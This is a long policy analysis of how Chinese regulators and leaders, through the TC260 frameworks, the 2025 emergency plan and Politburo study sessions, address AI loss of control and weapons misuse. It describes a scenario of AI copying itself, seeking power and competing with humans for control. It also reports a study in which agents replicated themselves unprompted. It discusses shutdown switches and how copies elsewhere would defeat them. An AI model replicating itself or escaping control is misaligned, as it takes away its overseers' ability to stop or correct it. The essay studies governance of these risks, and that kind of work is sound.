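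None of the ten guidelines for developers addresses loss of control. TC260 does not ask them to test whether a model can copy itself, to restrict its access to outside resources, or to make sure they can stop it. In the most relevant guideline, TC260 asks for "effective and reliable alignment algorithms" to keep "value and ethical risks" controllable. This could cover loss of control, since the framework classes uncontrollable AI as an ethical risk, but the rest of the guideline is about bias and the quality of training data. TC260 also asks developers to test models in sandboxes (isolated environments) and to be able to restore earlier versions of a commercial product. Both measures are relevant to loss of control, but the guidelines do not give that as a reason for them. AI Safety in China similarly concluded that the technical measures largely lacked provisions for frontier risks.

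The only guideline that mentions human control is for users in key sectors. They should ensure that AI products "operate under human authorization and remain subject to human control", and be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, China had made the same appeal to AI developers. The change matters because a ministry or a power company can supervise an AI product in its own offices, but has little influence over how the developer trained it.

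TC260 may have had little to recommend. Wu Shizhong, a former head of the state secrets administration, said in July 2024 that research on AI safety lagged significantly behind research on innovation, according to AI Safety in China. That would explain why the framework offers no remedy, but not why the drafters didn't at least repeat TC260's February request that developers watch for deception and self-replication.

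### Misuse in weapons

The weapons entry, in the real-world subclass, is about twice as long as the one on uncontrollable AI. TC260 warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It also warns that AI could help people design cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets.

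The measures are also more specific. Training data should exclude sensitive material about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. AI systems should not offer services beyond a preset scope or keep features that people might abuse. Companies should get better at tracing what their systems are used for, to prevent their use in making weapons of mass destruction. Service providers should reserve the right in their contracts to cut off customers who misuse a product.

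These measures have gaps. TC260 does not define sensitive data, and much of the data that would help someone make a biological weapon also helps medical researchers. TC260 also does not ask developers to test whether a finished model can provide information about weapons. The framework recommends releasing AI technologies as open source, but a company has trouble tracing the use of a model that anyone can download.

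The framework's provisions on cyber weapons are much weaker. Neither the rule on training data nor the measure on tracing mentions them. A separate entry warns of automated cyberattacks, for which the closing table lists a mechanism to stop anyone interfering with the model while it runs. This mechanism does not protect other people from attackers who use AI, because it only guards the AI system itself.

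| | Uncontrollable AI | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Cyber weapons and attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subclass | Ethical | Real world | Real world; cyberspace |
| Technical measures in the closing table | Emergency controls in key sectors | Limits on features and scope; tracing of end use | The same for cyber weapons; protection of the model for cyberattacks |
| Rule on training data | None | Exclude sensitive data | None |
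| Developer guideline that names the risk | None | None | None |
| Relevant guideline for others | Users in key sectors keep AI under human control | Providers may cut off customers who misuse a product | Providers may cut off customers who misuse a product |

The closing table is an unreliable guide to how seriously the drafters took each risk. The only technical measure it lists for AI failures in finance, traffic and medicine is tracing end use to prevent weapons manufacture, a match so poor that it may be a numbering error. A poor match between uncontrollable AI and its one measure is therefore weak evidence that the drafters neglected that risk. The developer guidelines mention neither risk, so they do not distinguish between the two either.

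The clearest difference is that TC260 proposed specific steps to keep weapons knowledge out of models and to keep dangerous customers from using them. The reason may be as much that such methods were familiar as that TC260 gave this risk priority. The entry's title uses the export-control term "dual-use items and technologies", and TC260 could adapt existing ways of keeping dangerous goods from the wrong people. These methods are designed to stop human wrongdoers, so they are much less useful against an AI that acts by itself.

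### Legal standing and stated purpose

Framework 1.0 is not binding. AI Safety in China's *2024 in Review* notes that it is not a formal standard, which puts it below even a recommended national standard. The framework contains no penalties or deadlines and assigns no measure to a named Chinese agency. Geopolitechs calls it a governance "toolbox", but also compares it to a "declaration" that sets out goals and principles.

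By contrast, TC260's February 2024 document on generative AI was already becoming a national standard. AI Safety in China describes the document as focused on domestic concerns, such as content that violates core socialist values. TC260's fullest warning about uncontrollable AI remained outside the standards system.

TC260 says in the first paragraph that the framework is meant to carry out the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) and promote consensus among governments, international organisations, companies and others. The framework also borrows the Initiative's language. Both texts open by calling AI "a new area of human development" and commit to "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security".

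The framework does not mention the Third Plenum decision, which came out seven weeks earlier. That would have been a short time to write the framework and gather comments from outside experts, so drafting had probably begun before the decision came out. The framework is therefore poor evidence of what the Central Committee meant by AI safety.

### Domestic developers or a foreign audience

In their analysis of the 2025 edition, Sheehan and Singer explain that the framework is best understood as diplomacy if the drafters wrote mainly for foreigners. If they wrote mainly for Chinese ministries and companies, it is more likely to reflect what Chinese experts think and to predict future rules.

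The framework's stated purpose and the official English translation that TC260 released with the Chinese text are the most obvious evidence that it was meant for a foreign audience. The drafters call for an AI governance institution within the United Nations and for studying an alliance to give developing countries a greater voice. They also complain that "certain countries" use export restrictions to disrupt the AI supply chain. Oxford Analytica's *China seeks to shape global AI safety* interprets the framework as a sign of Beijing's global ambitions, and SESEC's *China Releases AI Safety Governance Framework* describes it as neutral, adaptable and well suited to adoption abroad. The English text does not mention core socialist values, which would have made the framework harder for other countries to adopt.

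TC260's English version of the framework translated *anquan* in the title as "safety", while state media translated it as "security", as in Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). Both were writing in English, so the translators may simply have made different choices rather than adapting the title for different audiences.

The CAC arranged for the framework to be released at a domestic event, China Cybersecurity Week, on 9 September in Guangzhou. *Governance framework promotes AI security* (Qiu, 2024) describes the week as a nationwide event to raise public awareness. The industry executive Qiu quotes, from the network security company Topsec, talked about using AI to detect cyber threats. When Foreign Minister Wang Yi addressed a foreign audience at the United Nations two weeks later, he instead announced a plan to help developing countries build AI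 capacity, as AI Safety in China reports.

Much of the framework would also be of little use to foreigners. One of its technical measures is for AI services to comply with rules on cross-border data, and its guidelines include advice to government departments on protecting confidential material. SESEC praised the framework's suitability for export but expected new Chinese standards to follow it within months. In January 2025, TC260 released a draft plan of the standards needed to implement the framework, which Sheehan and Singer take as a sign that its main effects were domestic.

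However, the early follow-up mostly concerned content and data. Five days after the release, the CAC published draft rules on labelling AI-generated content, which the framework had called for. SESEC listed four related standards then open for public comment, covering basic requirements for generative AI services, data annotation, training data and content labels, but none was specifically about loss of control.

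The evidence that the framework was written for a domestic audience is therefore stronger for the document as a whole than for its sentence on uncontrollable AI. That sentence contained no instructions for Chinese developers, and it would have interested the foreign officials who had met with China at Bletchley the year before. But TC260 had already raised self-replication in its February document, which was meant for Chinese AI companies, so the drafters probably did not include the idea only to impress foreigners.

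## The emergency plan and the Politburo study session of early 2025

### Ding Xuexiang at Davos

Experts and a regulator wrote TC260's framework, and no top leader had put his name to it. On 21 January 2025, Ding Xuexiang spoke about AI risk at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Ding is the executive vice premier, sits on the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, and heads the Party's commission on science and technology.

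In his prepared speech, *Keeping to the Right Path of Multilateralism* (2025), Ding treated AI as a source of growth and worried that poor countries were falling behind in it. His list of major global challenges included climate change, food security and energy security, but not AI. He discussed AI's risks only afterwards, in reply to a question from Klaus Schwab, the forum's founder.

*Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), from the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, is the official account of the reply. Ding compared AI to a car on an expressway, whose driver dares to accelerate only if he trusts the brakes. He said that China was developing AI mainly for economic growth and better lives, and would not "engage in excessive international competition". He warned that disorderly competition between countries would become a "gray rhino", a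 likely and visible danger that is neglected. He wanted the United Nations to lead on rules, as it had on nuclear safety and biosecurity, so that AI would be "Ali Baba's treasure cave" and not a "Pandora's box".

China Daily's English report, *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance* (Cao, 2025), comes closer to describing loss of control when it refers to a Pandora's box of "uncontrollable risks". That phrase appears in neither the official account nor the separate English version published by Geopolitechs, so the reporter probably added it.

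Analysts disagreed about whether Ding had said anything new. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) took his reply as a sign of heightened concern. Chinese leaders rarely call a specific risk a grey rhino, and when they used the label in finance, government action tended to accompany it. *Ding Xuexiang reiterates China's AI positions at Davos* (2025), from the policy research firm Trivium China, took the opposite view, as its title indicates, that he was restating existing positions.

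Trivium's reading fits the text better. The "rhino" Ding warned about was rivalry between states, which no Chinese regulator can control alone, and his warning matched Beijing's standing complaint about American export controls. He was reassuring a foreign audience when he said that China already had "robust regulatory systems" for AI and was confident it could manage the technology. Only six months earlier, the Third Plenum decision had told officials to establish such a system.

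### One item in the national emergency plan

On 25 February 2025 Xinhua published a new overall plan for national emergencies, which the Central Committee and the State Council had jointly issued to replace one from 2005. It covers emergencies ranging from floods to riots, and officials can face discipline under it for failing to write local emergency plans or hold drills.

AI appears once in the plan's 19 pages, in the passage on monitoring. The passage requires "all localities and relevant departments" (各地各有关部门) to improve their monitoring networks and lists 22 things to watch. The list begins with weather, rivers and earthquakes, and also includes forests, oceans, objects in space, critical infrastructure, traffic, the movement of people, infectious disease, animal epidemics, crop pests, food and medicines, unusual movements in finance, and network data security. The last item is "AI safety"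 (人工智能安全), which the plan does not define. Officials are to collect and share information on all of these, spot early signs of an emergency, and propose warnings and countermeasures.

The plan sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and public order incidents, and gives examples of each. The accidents include nuclear accidents and failures of cybersecurity, data security and information security. The plan does not mention AI in any class or give any agency an AI task. The police, the health commission, the emergency ministry and the environment ministry each cover a field, and the CAC, under its Party name, coordinates the response to cyber, data and information security emergencies. An AI accident might fall to the CAC as one of these emergencies, but the plan does not specify this.

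Some of the plan's general provisions would help in a serious AI emergency. Under the plan, officials should raise the level of response "decisively" for extreme events that are improbable but very dangerous, and the leadership can create a new national command body if no existing one fits. The list of accidents is also open-ended. In principle, officials could therefore use the plan to respond to an escaped AI system, but it does not specify what to look for or whom to call.

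Some foreign readers made much more of the single mention. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a research paper, cites it as evidence that China classes AI incidents alongside natural disasters and that the authorities envisage catastrophes worse than ordinary software failures. The paper describes a list of potential emergencies that includes AI alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. But the list is of things to monitor, many of them harmless in themselves, such as grassland and traffic, and the plan's classification of emergencies omits AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic Risk*, a conference version of the paper, is more careful, describing China's concrete mechanisms for preventing and warning of AI emergencies as still under development.

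TC260 filled part of the gap with a guide on emergencies in generative AI services, which it drafted in December 2024 and issued in September 2025. The guide defines four levels of severity. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the guide's example for the highest level is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, and its example for the next level is a mass leak of sensitive personal data.

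Three days after Xinhua published the plan, the Politburo held a study session on public safety. CSIS translated the readout as *Xi Jinping Emphasizes Unwavering Implementation of the Holistic Approach to National Security*. According to Concordia AI, Xi again listed AI with the public dangers named in the Third Plenum decision and asked officials to prevent harm in these fields before it happened.

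### The study session of 25 April 2025

The next study session was entirely about AI. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation with notes, identifies only one earlier session on the subject, in October 2018. The official topic was "strengthening the development and supervision of artificial intelligence". Xinhua's headline was about self-reliance, practical applications and "healthy and orderly" development, and did not mention supervision.

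Zheng Nanning, a professor and former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture. He works on computer vision and pattern recognition and started a well-known Chinese competition for self-driving vehicles, as Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* recounts. AI Safety in China found that he had rarely discussed large models in public. If the leadership had been worried mainly about frontier AI, there would have been more obvious people to invite, such as Andrew Yao.

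An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, drew a more hopeful conclusion, noting that both men who had lectured the Politburo on AI were outspoken about risk. The evidence for this is thin. Gao Wen, who lectured in 2018, co-wrote his paper on the dangers of general AI in 2021, so it cannot explain why the Party chose him three years earlier. Zheng has called AI a double-edged sword and said that people have used technology in ways that "even cause disasters for humanity", but many engineers would say the same.

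The readout has two short paragraphs on the occasion and the lecture, then six reporting what Xi said. The table gives each one's share of the Chinese text, which has about 750 characters without punctuation.

| Paragraph | Matter | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | AI as a strategic technology; China's progress and its weaknesses in theory and core technology; improving supervision | 25% |
| 2 | Basic research, high-end chips, basic software, AI for science | 15% |
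| 3 | Data, industrial applications, computing power | 16% |
| 4 | Tax, procurement, finance, education, talent | 16% |
| 5 | Risks, laws, monitoring and emergency response | 13% |
| 6 | International cooperation, the Global South, global standards | 15% |

In CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping*, the paragraph on risk is the shortest. The three before it, on research, industry and state support, make up nearly half the text, and most of the opening paragraph covers the same subjects. Only one clause mentions chips, but it is a forceful call to "concentrate our efforts on conquering" core technologies.

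In the paragraph on risk, Xi says that AI brings "unprecedented development opportunities, but also unprecedented risks and challenges". He tells officials to quickly draft laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical standards, and to build "a technology monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response system". These measures are meant to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. He does not say what the risks are, and the readout names no agency to build the system and no deadline.

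### What had changed since 2018

The first session took place on 31 October 2018, a year after the State Council's AI plan. Xi's concerns about industry were much the same then. He wanted China to lead in basic theory, hold the core technologies "in our own hands", and use its abundant data and large market. The sentences on risk came near the end of a paragraph about public services, after smart cities and AI in policing. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), officials were to "strengthen the analysis and prevention of potential risks", study legal and ethical questions, and improve laws.

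| Wording in April 2025 | Before April 2025 | What was new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Safe, reliable and controllable" | The 2017 plan and the 2018 session | Nothing |
| Laws, regulations and ethical standards | The 2018 session | An instruction to hurry; rules for applications |
| "Technology monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response" | Similar mechanisms in the 2021 ethical norms and the February 2025 emergency plan | The phrase itself |
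| "Unprecedented risks and challenges" | "Potential risks" in 2018 | The adjective, and risks no longer merely potential |
| AI as an "international public good" | A related phrase in a 2024 statement by scientists | Its use by the leadership |

The session's topic had also changed since 2018, when it was the current state and trends of AI development and did not mention supervision. Risk now had its own paragraph, which Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI considered unusual in a document of this rank. They were writing in a forum that DigiChina, a Stanford University project, held in the week after the session.

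The phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" is weak evidence of new concern. Officials had been repeating it for seven years, through several generations of AI, and would probably have included it whether or not they had become more worried. Its absence would have been more informative. "Controllable" (可控) is also ambiguous, because the readout uses it in two places. In the paragraph on chips, it is part of *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), which describes hardware and software that foreigners cannot cut off. In the paragraph on risk, it could mean that people can control the systems, but it could also refer to national sovereignty, which is how Sheehan reads the word in the 2017 plan.

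The slogan "safe, reliable and controllable" does not necessarily reflect concern about loss of control. Ten days before the session, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, used it in an essay on national security in the Party's theoretical journal. He also wrote that AI could reshape civilisation and the balance of power, and accused advanced countries of maliciously blocking latecomers. AI Safety in China thought the slogan suggested a concern about loss of control, but this reads too much into it, because Chen's other points were about states and power.

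The phrase about monitoring, warning and response is more informative, because Xi did not need to add it. ChinaTalk's contributor thought it echoed the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese institutes launched in Paris that February, whose documents proposed "early warning thresholds" for AI that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The February plan is a closer source, since it includes monitoring, warning and response among the stages of emergency work, along with prevention and recovery. Xi's staff may simply have applied the state's ordinary language for floods and epidemics to AI. That would still be a change from 2018, when risk was mainly a subject for research and legislation. The phrase implies that something may go wrong suddenly and that officials must be ready to act, but it could apply to a wave of deepfakes as well as to a model that copies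 itself.

The sentence on "unprecedented" opportunities and risks soon became routine. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the Chinese government issued in July 2025, repeats it character for character, so later uses are weaker evidence than the first.

### How analysts read the session

In the DigiChina forum, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called the sentence on unprecedented risks Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far. He took the call for monitoring and new laws as a sign that regulation was imminent. AI Safety in China similarly reported "a strong signal" that the leadership was paying more attention to both development and safety. A later Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) described attention to both as rising together. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January, Beijing pushed harder for growth and self-sufficiency in AI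 and also began to talk more concretely about catastrophic risk.

Other commentators paid little attention to the safety paragraph. Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025) summarised Xi's demands in five points, only one of them about regulation. It predicted a surge in state funding, much of which local officials would waste on favoured companies. In the DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society read the passage on chips as a response to American technology policy and to the prospect of falling behind in AI, which he thought Chinese leaders probably saw as an existential threat. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded that China meant to compete by using AI throughout its economy and was not racing to build general AI.

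Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little the message had changed while the technology had changed so much. The readout doesn't mention generative AI, large language models, reasoning models or agents, let alone superintelligence. She and Singer judged it by different standards. The paragraph on risk was a clear step compared with what Xi had said before, but a small one given what had happened in AI since 2018.

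Singer also saw foreign influence in Xi's remark that AI could be a public good, since Chinese and foreign scientists had used a similar phrase at a 2024 meeting in Venice. ChinaTalk's contributor objected that the scientists meant AI safety, which benefits every country because it lowers a shared risk, while Xi meant AI itself, in a paragraph about helping poorer countries acquire it. The text supports this objection, so the similar wording is poor evidence that Xi had adopted the scientists' concern.

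Wagner and Zhou gave the most defensible verdict, that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" China's existing position. They doubted that it would speed up new rules much, because the standards bodies already had detailed work plans. The speech can still matter without changing direction, because a ministry that wants to work on AI safety can now treat it as a respectable use of time. From October 2025, legislators did take up some of the session's requests. But five paragraphs of the speech covered other subjects, and progress on chips and industrial growth is easier to measure when the ministry's officials are considered for promotion.

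### Loss of control and the limits of a readout

The readout does not mention loss of control (*shikong*) or describe AI that deceives people, copies itself or resists shutdown. It covers tax policy and school curricula but omits even the milder line in Xi's own 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative about AI always remaining under human control.

The readout only summarizes the meeting, so the omission is limited evidence of what was discussed. According to ChinaTalk, a session lasts about two hours, and the lecture takes up most of it. Xinhua covered the lecture and the discussion in two sentences, without reporting what Zheng taught, what he recommended, or whether anybody asked about AI escaping control. Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible but unconfirmed that frontier risks came up, since security experts and standards bodies were by then discussing them. The Party sometimes publishes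 Xi's remarks at these meetings in full. In his speech to the Politburo's 24th session, on future industries, he bluntly warned local governments against "burning money" on fashionable projects. When DigiChina's contributors wrote about the April session, Xinhua's summary was the most extensive public account of it.

A study session readout is mainly evidence of what the leadership wanted officials to hear. Party staff choose the lecturer and work on the text with him, in one case for more than three months, and there may be several rehearsals. The line is usually settled before the meeting, so the readout seldom records leaders changing their minds. The April 2025 readout included readiness for AI emergencies but did not specify what kind. Officials sometimes act on such messages, though slowly. For example, the industry ministry quoted a 2019 session on blockchain in guidance it issued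 in 2021.

A Politburo study session in November 2025 gives a small clue about the unprecedented risks that Xi mentioned but did not specify in April. The session covered the control of online content, where one would most expect the Party to fear AI. CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* notes that Xi seemed to regard AI more as a help to the Party's control of the internet than as a threat to it. If he held the same view in April, he probably did not mean only online speech. He could have meant many other risks, including job losses, cyberattacks and dependence on American chips.

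## The revised framework of September 2025

TC260 released Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025, a year after the first version and five months after the Politburo's study session on AI. Both versions came out during China Cybersecurity Week. In the preface, the drafters explained that AI had advanced "beyond expectation". *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a China Daily article, identifies these advances as reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and small, efficient models that anyone can download and run. The drafters also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles, which they had not done in 2024.

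The new edition had the same modest standing as the first. In its release notice, translated by Geopolitechs, the CAC called the framework a TC260 technical document and described its own role as guidance. The national computer emergency response centre organised the drafting. Sheehan and Singer found that the acknowledgments include the most influential technical organisations close to the government, along with leading laboratories, universities and companies. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, credits "the Chinese government" with drafting the framework in collaboration with such bodies. This description implies more authority than the CAC claimed.

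### What changed on loss of control

| | Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Framework 2.0, September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principles | Four, none about human control | A fifth, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control |
| Scenario | AI acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and competes with humans for control | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence |
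| Human decision | Users in key sectors keep AI under human control | A human control system at critical stages of AI systems |
| Emergency stop | "Emergency management and control measures" in key sectors | Circuit breakers and one-click control for extreme situations |
| Grading | Registration of systems above an unstated computing threshold | Five levels of risk, judged by three factors |
| Guidelines | For four groups of people and organisations | For each stage of a system's life |

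In a commentary reported by Jiang, Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity specialist at Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the new principle is meant to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable as it evolves, guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival, and keep AI firmly under human control.

The four older principles could apply to almost any new technology, but the fifth concerns a danger specific to AI. Its addition is therefore better evidence of concern than another entry in a long list of risks would be. Adding the principle was also politically safe, because Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative had already called for human control.

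The scenario changed less than the principles did. The new part is the beginning, in which AI makes sudden, unexpected "leaps" in intelligence.

This addition matters because a sudden leap would leave regulators little time to respond, and a safety test from the month before might be useless for judging the new system. If AI improves gradually, regulators can watch for warning signs and tighten the rules as systems become more capable. The sentence gives no cause for a sudden leap and dates it only to "in the future". It does not mention recursive self-improvement, the cause that Gao Wen and his co-authors had discussed in 2021.

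Chinese researchers were already testing one of the behaviours in the scenario. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, a paper from the summer of 2025, a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory studied whether AI agents would copy themselves without being told to. The agents faced either a sudden rise in system load or a reduction in their computing resources. The team checked separately whether each agent recognised a need to act, formed an intention to replicate, made a working copy and verified that the copy had achieved its purpose. According to Concordia AI, more than half of the 21 models tested showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication".

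An agent that copies itself to handle heavy traffic may only be making a poor engineering decision. The experiment therefore makes the self-copying in TC260's scenario more plausible, but it is not evidence that models seek power or become self-aware.

### Derivative risks

TC260 added a third class of risk to the first edition's inherent and application risks. These "derivative" risks are the wider effects of large-scale adoption on society and the environment. TC260 warned that AI would weaken the value of labour and reduce demand for it, and that a disorderly rush to build computing centres would use up electricity, land and water. It also worried that people would become emotionally dependent on human-like chatbots and lose the ability to study and create independently.

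Jiang reports that the framework lists the loss-of-control scenario among these derivative risks. The placement is strange because a model could escape from the laboratory that trained it before the public had used it. But the class is meant for harms to society as a whole, so a reader could take the move as a sign that the scenario is now given more importance.

Neither inference is very strong, because the loss-of-control scenario seems to have moved along with the risks it was previously grouped with, discrimination and upheaval in the social order. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* puts the amplification of bias in the derivative class, and Jiang puts the challenge to the traditional social order there too. The drafters probably moved the whole group without reconsidering what kind of danger a runaway AI would be.

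### Five grades of risk

Unlike the first edition, Framework 2.0 grades risks by severity, using five levels that SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Regulators are to judge a system by how intelligent it is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. The CAC said only that the drafters were "exploring" methods of grading. Sheehan and Singer found the scheme high-level and a bit bureaucratic.

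The scheme could be useful against loss of control because it grades systems partly on their intelligence, unlike a rule based only on the number of users. But the other two factors measure use, so a very capable model that a company had trained but not released might receive a low grade unless regulators let intelligence determine the grade.

TC260 also left each sector's regulators to adapt the grades. That works for a diagnostic tool or a credit model, since a health or banking regulator knows what a serious failure would look like. But a general-purpose model belongs to no sector, and the danger of its escaping control arises partly from that generality. Creating more levels did not solve this problem. TC260 soon began to prepare a formal standard on grading "Artificial Intelligence Application", and its title suggests the same focus on use.

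### The measures for human control

The most prominent measure is a call for "a human control system" at "critical stages of AI systems", so that people keep the final decision. It appears in a new appendix, "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI", which lists loss of control first. Unlike the 2024 guideline for users in key sectors, this measure could also apply to a developer training a model.

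Its wording is still too general to follow without more instructions, because it does not specify which stages are critical or who should set up the control system. These details matter particularly for AI agents, which may take hundreds of small steps to finish a task. If a person had to approve every step, there would be little reason to use an agent. Someone would have to decide which steps need approval, such as spending money, copying files to another machine or changing the agent's own permissions. Jiang writes that the appendix "mandates" ultimate human control, but the document is not binding.

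For emergencies, TC260 suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control". A circuit breaker stops a system when something goes wrong, and one-click control presumably lets a person stop it with a single command. Sheehan and Singer present these as countermeasures to loss of control in "extreme situations". These measures are clearer than the emergency measure of 2024.

An engineer could build such a switch, but would need to know what should trigger it, who may use it and how often to test it. It would work best against an ordinary malfunction because, like the 2024 measure, it could not stop copies of the model elsewhere. A sudden leap in ability would make the switch harder to use in time, because the operators would have to recognise the danger before the model could act.

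Geopolitechs also lists measures for developers to be able to return to an earlier version of a model during research and development, and for companies to check outside tools for vulnerabilities before deployment and keep logs during operation. These are ordinary engineering practices that TC260 could have recommended without being worried about runaway AI, and they are specific enough for a company to adopt at once. Logs could help investigators work out what an agent had done, and checking its tools could close off one way for attackers to take it over.

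The appendix also covers aligning AI with human values, which the first edition had already called on developers to do. Of these measures, keeping the final decision for people comes closest to limiting AI's autonomy. It restricts what an AI system may decide, but not how capable a company may make it.

Sheehan and Singer found the call for an "AI safety assessment system" particularly notable among the broader governance proposals. Such a system could support the other measures, because operators must recognise a dangerous model before they can stop it. But Sheehan and Singer cautioned that the science of measuring AI risks was immature everywhere, and that China's evaluations of frontier risks lagged behind those of the United States.

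In the 2025 edition, TC260 also replaced its guidelines for four groups with more than 30 measures arranged by stage, from research and development through deployment and operation to use. SESEC thinks this leaves fewer gaps, but the new arrangement may also make responsibility less clear, since different companies often handle different stages. A firm that builds a service on a downloaded model can keep logs and shut the service down, but it cannot retrain the original model or withdraw it from other users.

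### Weapons and open models beside loss of control

Framework 2.0 does not rank its nearly thirty risks, so TC260's attention to other severe dangers is a useful comparison. The drafters explained the danger of weapons in more detail than before, noting that models learn from broad collections of text that may include the basics of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that some systems can also look up information in outside sources. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern AI model inevitably involves such knowledge.

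The quoted remedy is to exclude sensitive data from training, which TC260 had already recommended in 2024. This remedy does not fully match the new explanation, because a model might still look up a dangerous fact it never learned in training.

The discussion of open-source models was newer. TC260 warned that these models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", and that a flaw in one model can spread to all the products built on it. The only countermeasure it proposed was to better assess how such flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

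Loss of control gained more in this edition than either of these dangers. It received its own principle, first place in the appendix and a specific emergency mechanism. In the first edition, weapons had received the more specific measures. The difference may reflect the burden on Chinese companies as well as the level of concern about each danger. The companies were releasing open models rapidly, and the government generally supported them. Restricting those releases would have hurt the companies immediately, while a recommendation to install an emergency switch places little burden on them.

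None of this displaced control of political content, which Sheehan and Singer expected to remain the main driver of China's binding AI rules.

### What the commentators added

The CAC published a commentary on its website by Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to Jiang, Wang wrote that the core objective had changed from simply preventing risks to keeping technology under human control, which he called a "major leap" in the logic of governance. He wrote that the framework was meant to guard the bottom line of national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. He thought the new class of risks went beyond familiar subjects such as "harmful content" and "cognitive confrontation".

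Hong Yanqing used even stronger language, writing that the update had brought "existential risks" into policy considerations (in Sheehan and Singer's translation). His examples were the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour. Elsewhere in his commentary, he emphasised that China was responding to international ideas such as "trustworthy AI" and "AI for good". The new principle may therefore have been partly meant for foreign readers, who would recognise the word "trustworthy".

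Reports of the framework can easily confuse these commentaries with its text. The passage that Jiang quotes from the framework includes the leap in intelligence, the self-copying and the struggle for control. Jiang also writes that AI systems might seek "to break free of human control", a phrase that resembles later headlines about AI "breaking loose". That phrase is the reporter's summary of the framework, and Wang did not write it. It is less clear whether Hong's mention of human survival comes from the framework, because he was explaining the new principle's purpose and may have been following its wording.

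Wang's description of human control as the "core objective" was his own interpretation, and it overstates the 2025 framework's emphasis on control. Human control is the subject of one of the five principles and a small share of the listed risks. Most of the other risks would need attention even if AI could never escape human control. Wang also had some professional interest in the matter, since his laboratory researches dangers such as self-replication, though that does not make him wrong.

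The CAC's own release notice is much calmer. It does not mention loss of control, human survival or the new principle. It refers to "new opportunities and challenges", and an unnamed official of the emergency response centre speaks of innovation, international cooperation and a "controllable" AI ecosystem. Publishing Wang's warning about humanity's survival under his own name shows that the CAC considered the subject acceptable. It is weaker evidence that the agency shared his view of what mattered most.

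### A preview of standards?

Sheehan and Singer argue that Framework 2.0 could preview China's technical standards, and possibly its regulations. They compare it to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding rules much faster. They cite as precedent the draft standards plan that followed the first edition within four months. Some of the planned standards, on labelling AI-generated content, had taken effect by October 2025.

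TC260 acted even faster in one respect after the second edition, inviting organisations to help draft the standard on grading ten days after its release. Sheehan and Singer also point out that China did not launch the framework at the United Nations meetings the following week. It instead presented an initiative on spreading AI through other countries' economies, which supports their view that the framework was mainly for a domestic audience.

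This is good evidence that parts of the framework will become standards, but not that the parts on loss of control will. Labelling deals with content, where the CAC already had years of experience and several binding rules. Grading covers AI risk in general. The standards plans of early 2025 would be a closer precedent, since Concordia AI found that they include frontier risks, but a committee can take years to write a standard after putting the subject in a plan.

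A week after releasing Framework 2.0, TC260 issued a guide on emergencies in generative AI services. Concordia AI found brief references in the guide to cyberattacks carried out with AI but none to loss of control. The omission is less damaging because the guide was drafted before the new principle. Under the guide, companies are to monitor models in real time, be ready to suspend a service and report significant incidents to regulators, and some of these procedures could also be useful in a more serious emergency.

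A more basic objection is that technical experts wrote the framework, and their concerns may not be those of China's leaders. Geopolitechs observes that academics were debating AI governance intensely while the government had become much more cautious, and that many of the academics' discussions seemed to have little influence on policy. It argues that the CAC was in no hurry to issue new binding rules and was using TC260's annual updates to maintain its influence. An agency with that motive would want each edition to look important and up to date, whatever its leaders thought about loss of control.

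Statements from other parts of the state support the objection. Nine days after the release, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the UN Security Council that AI should stay under human control at all times, but the dangers he described were autonomous weapons and misuse by terrorists. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that the government's arms control white paper covered the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals but no other way AI could help with weapons or cyberattacks, while the framework had covered far more. The same newsletter describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that artificial general intelligence might escape control but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term.

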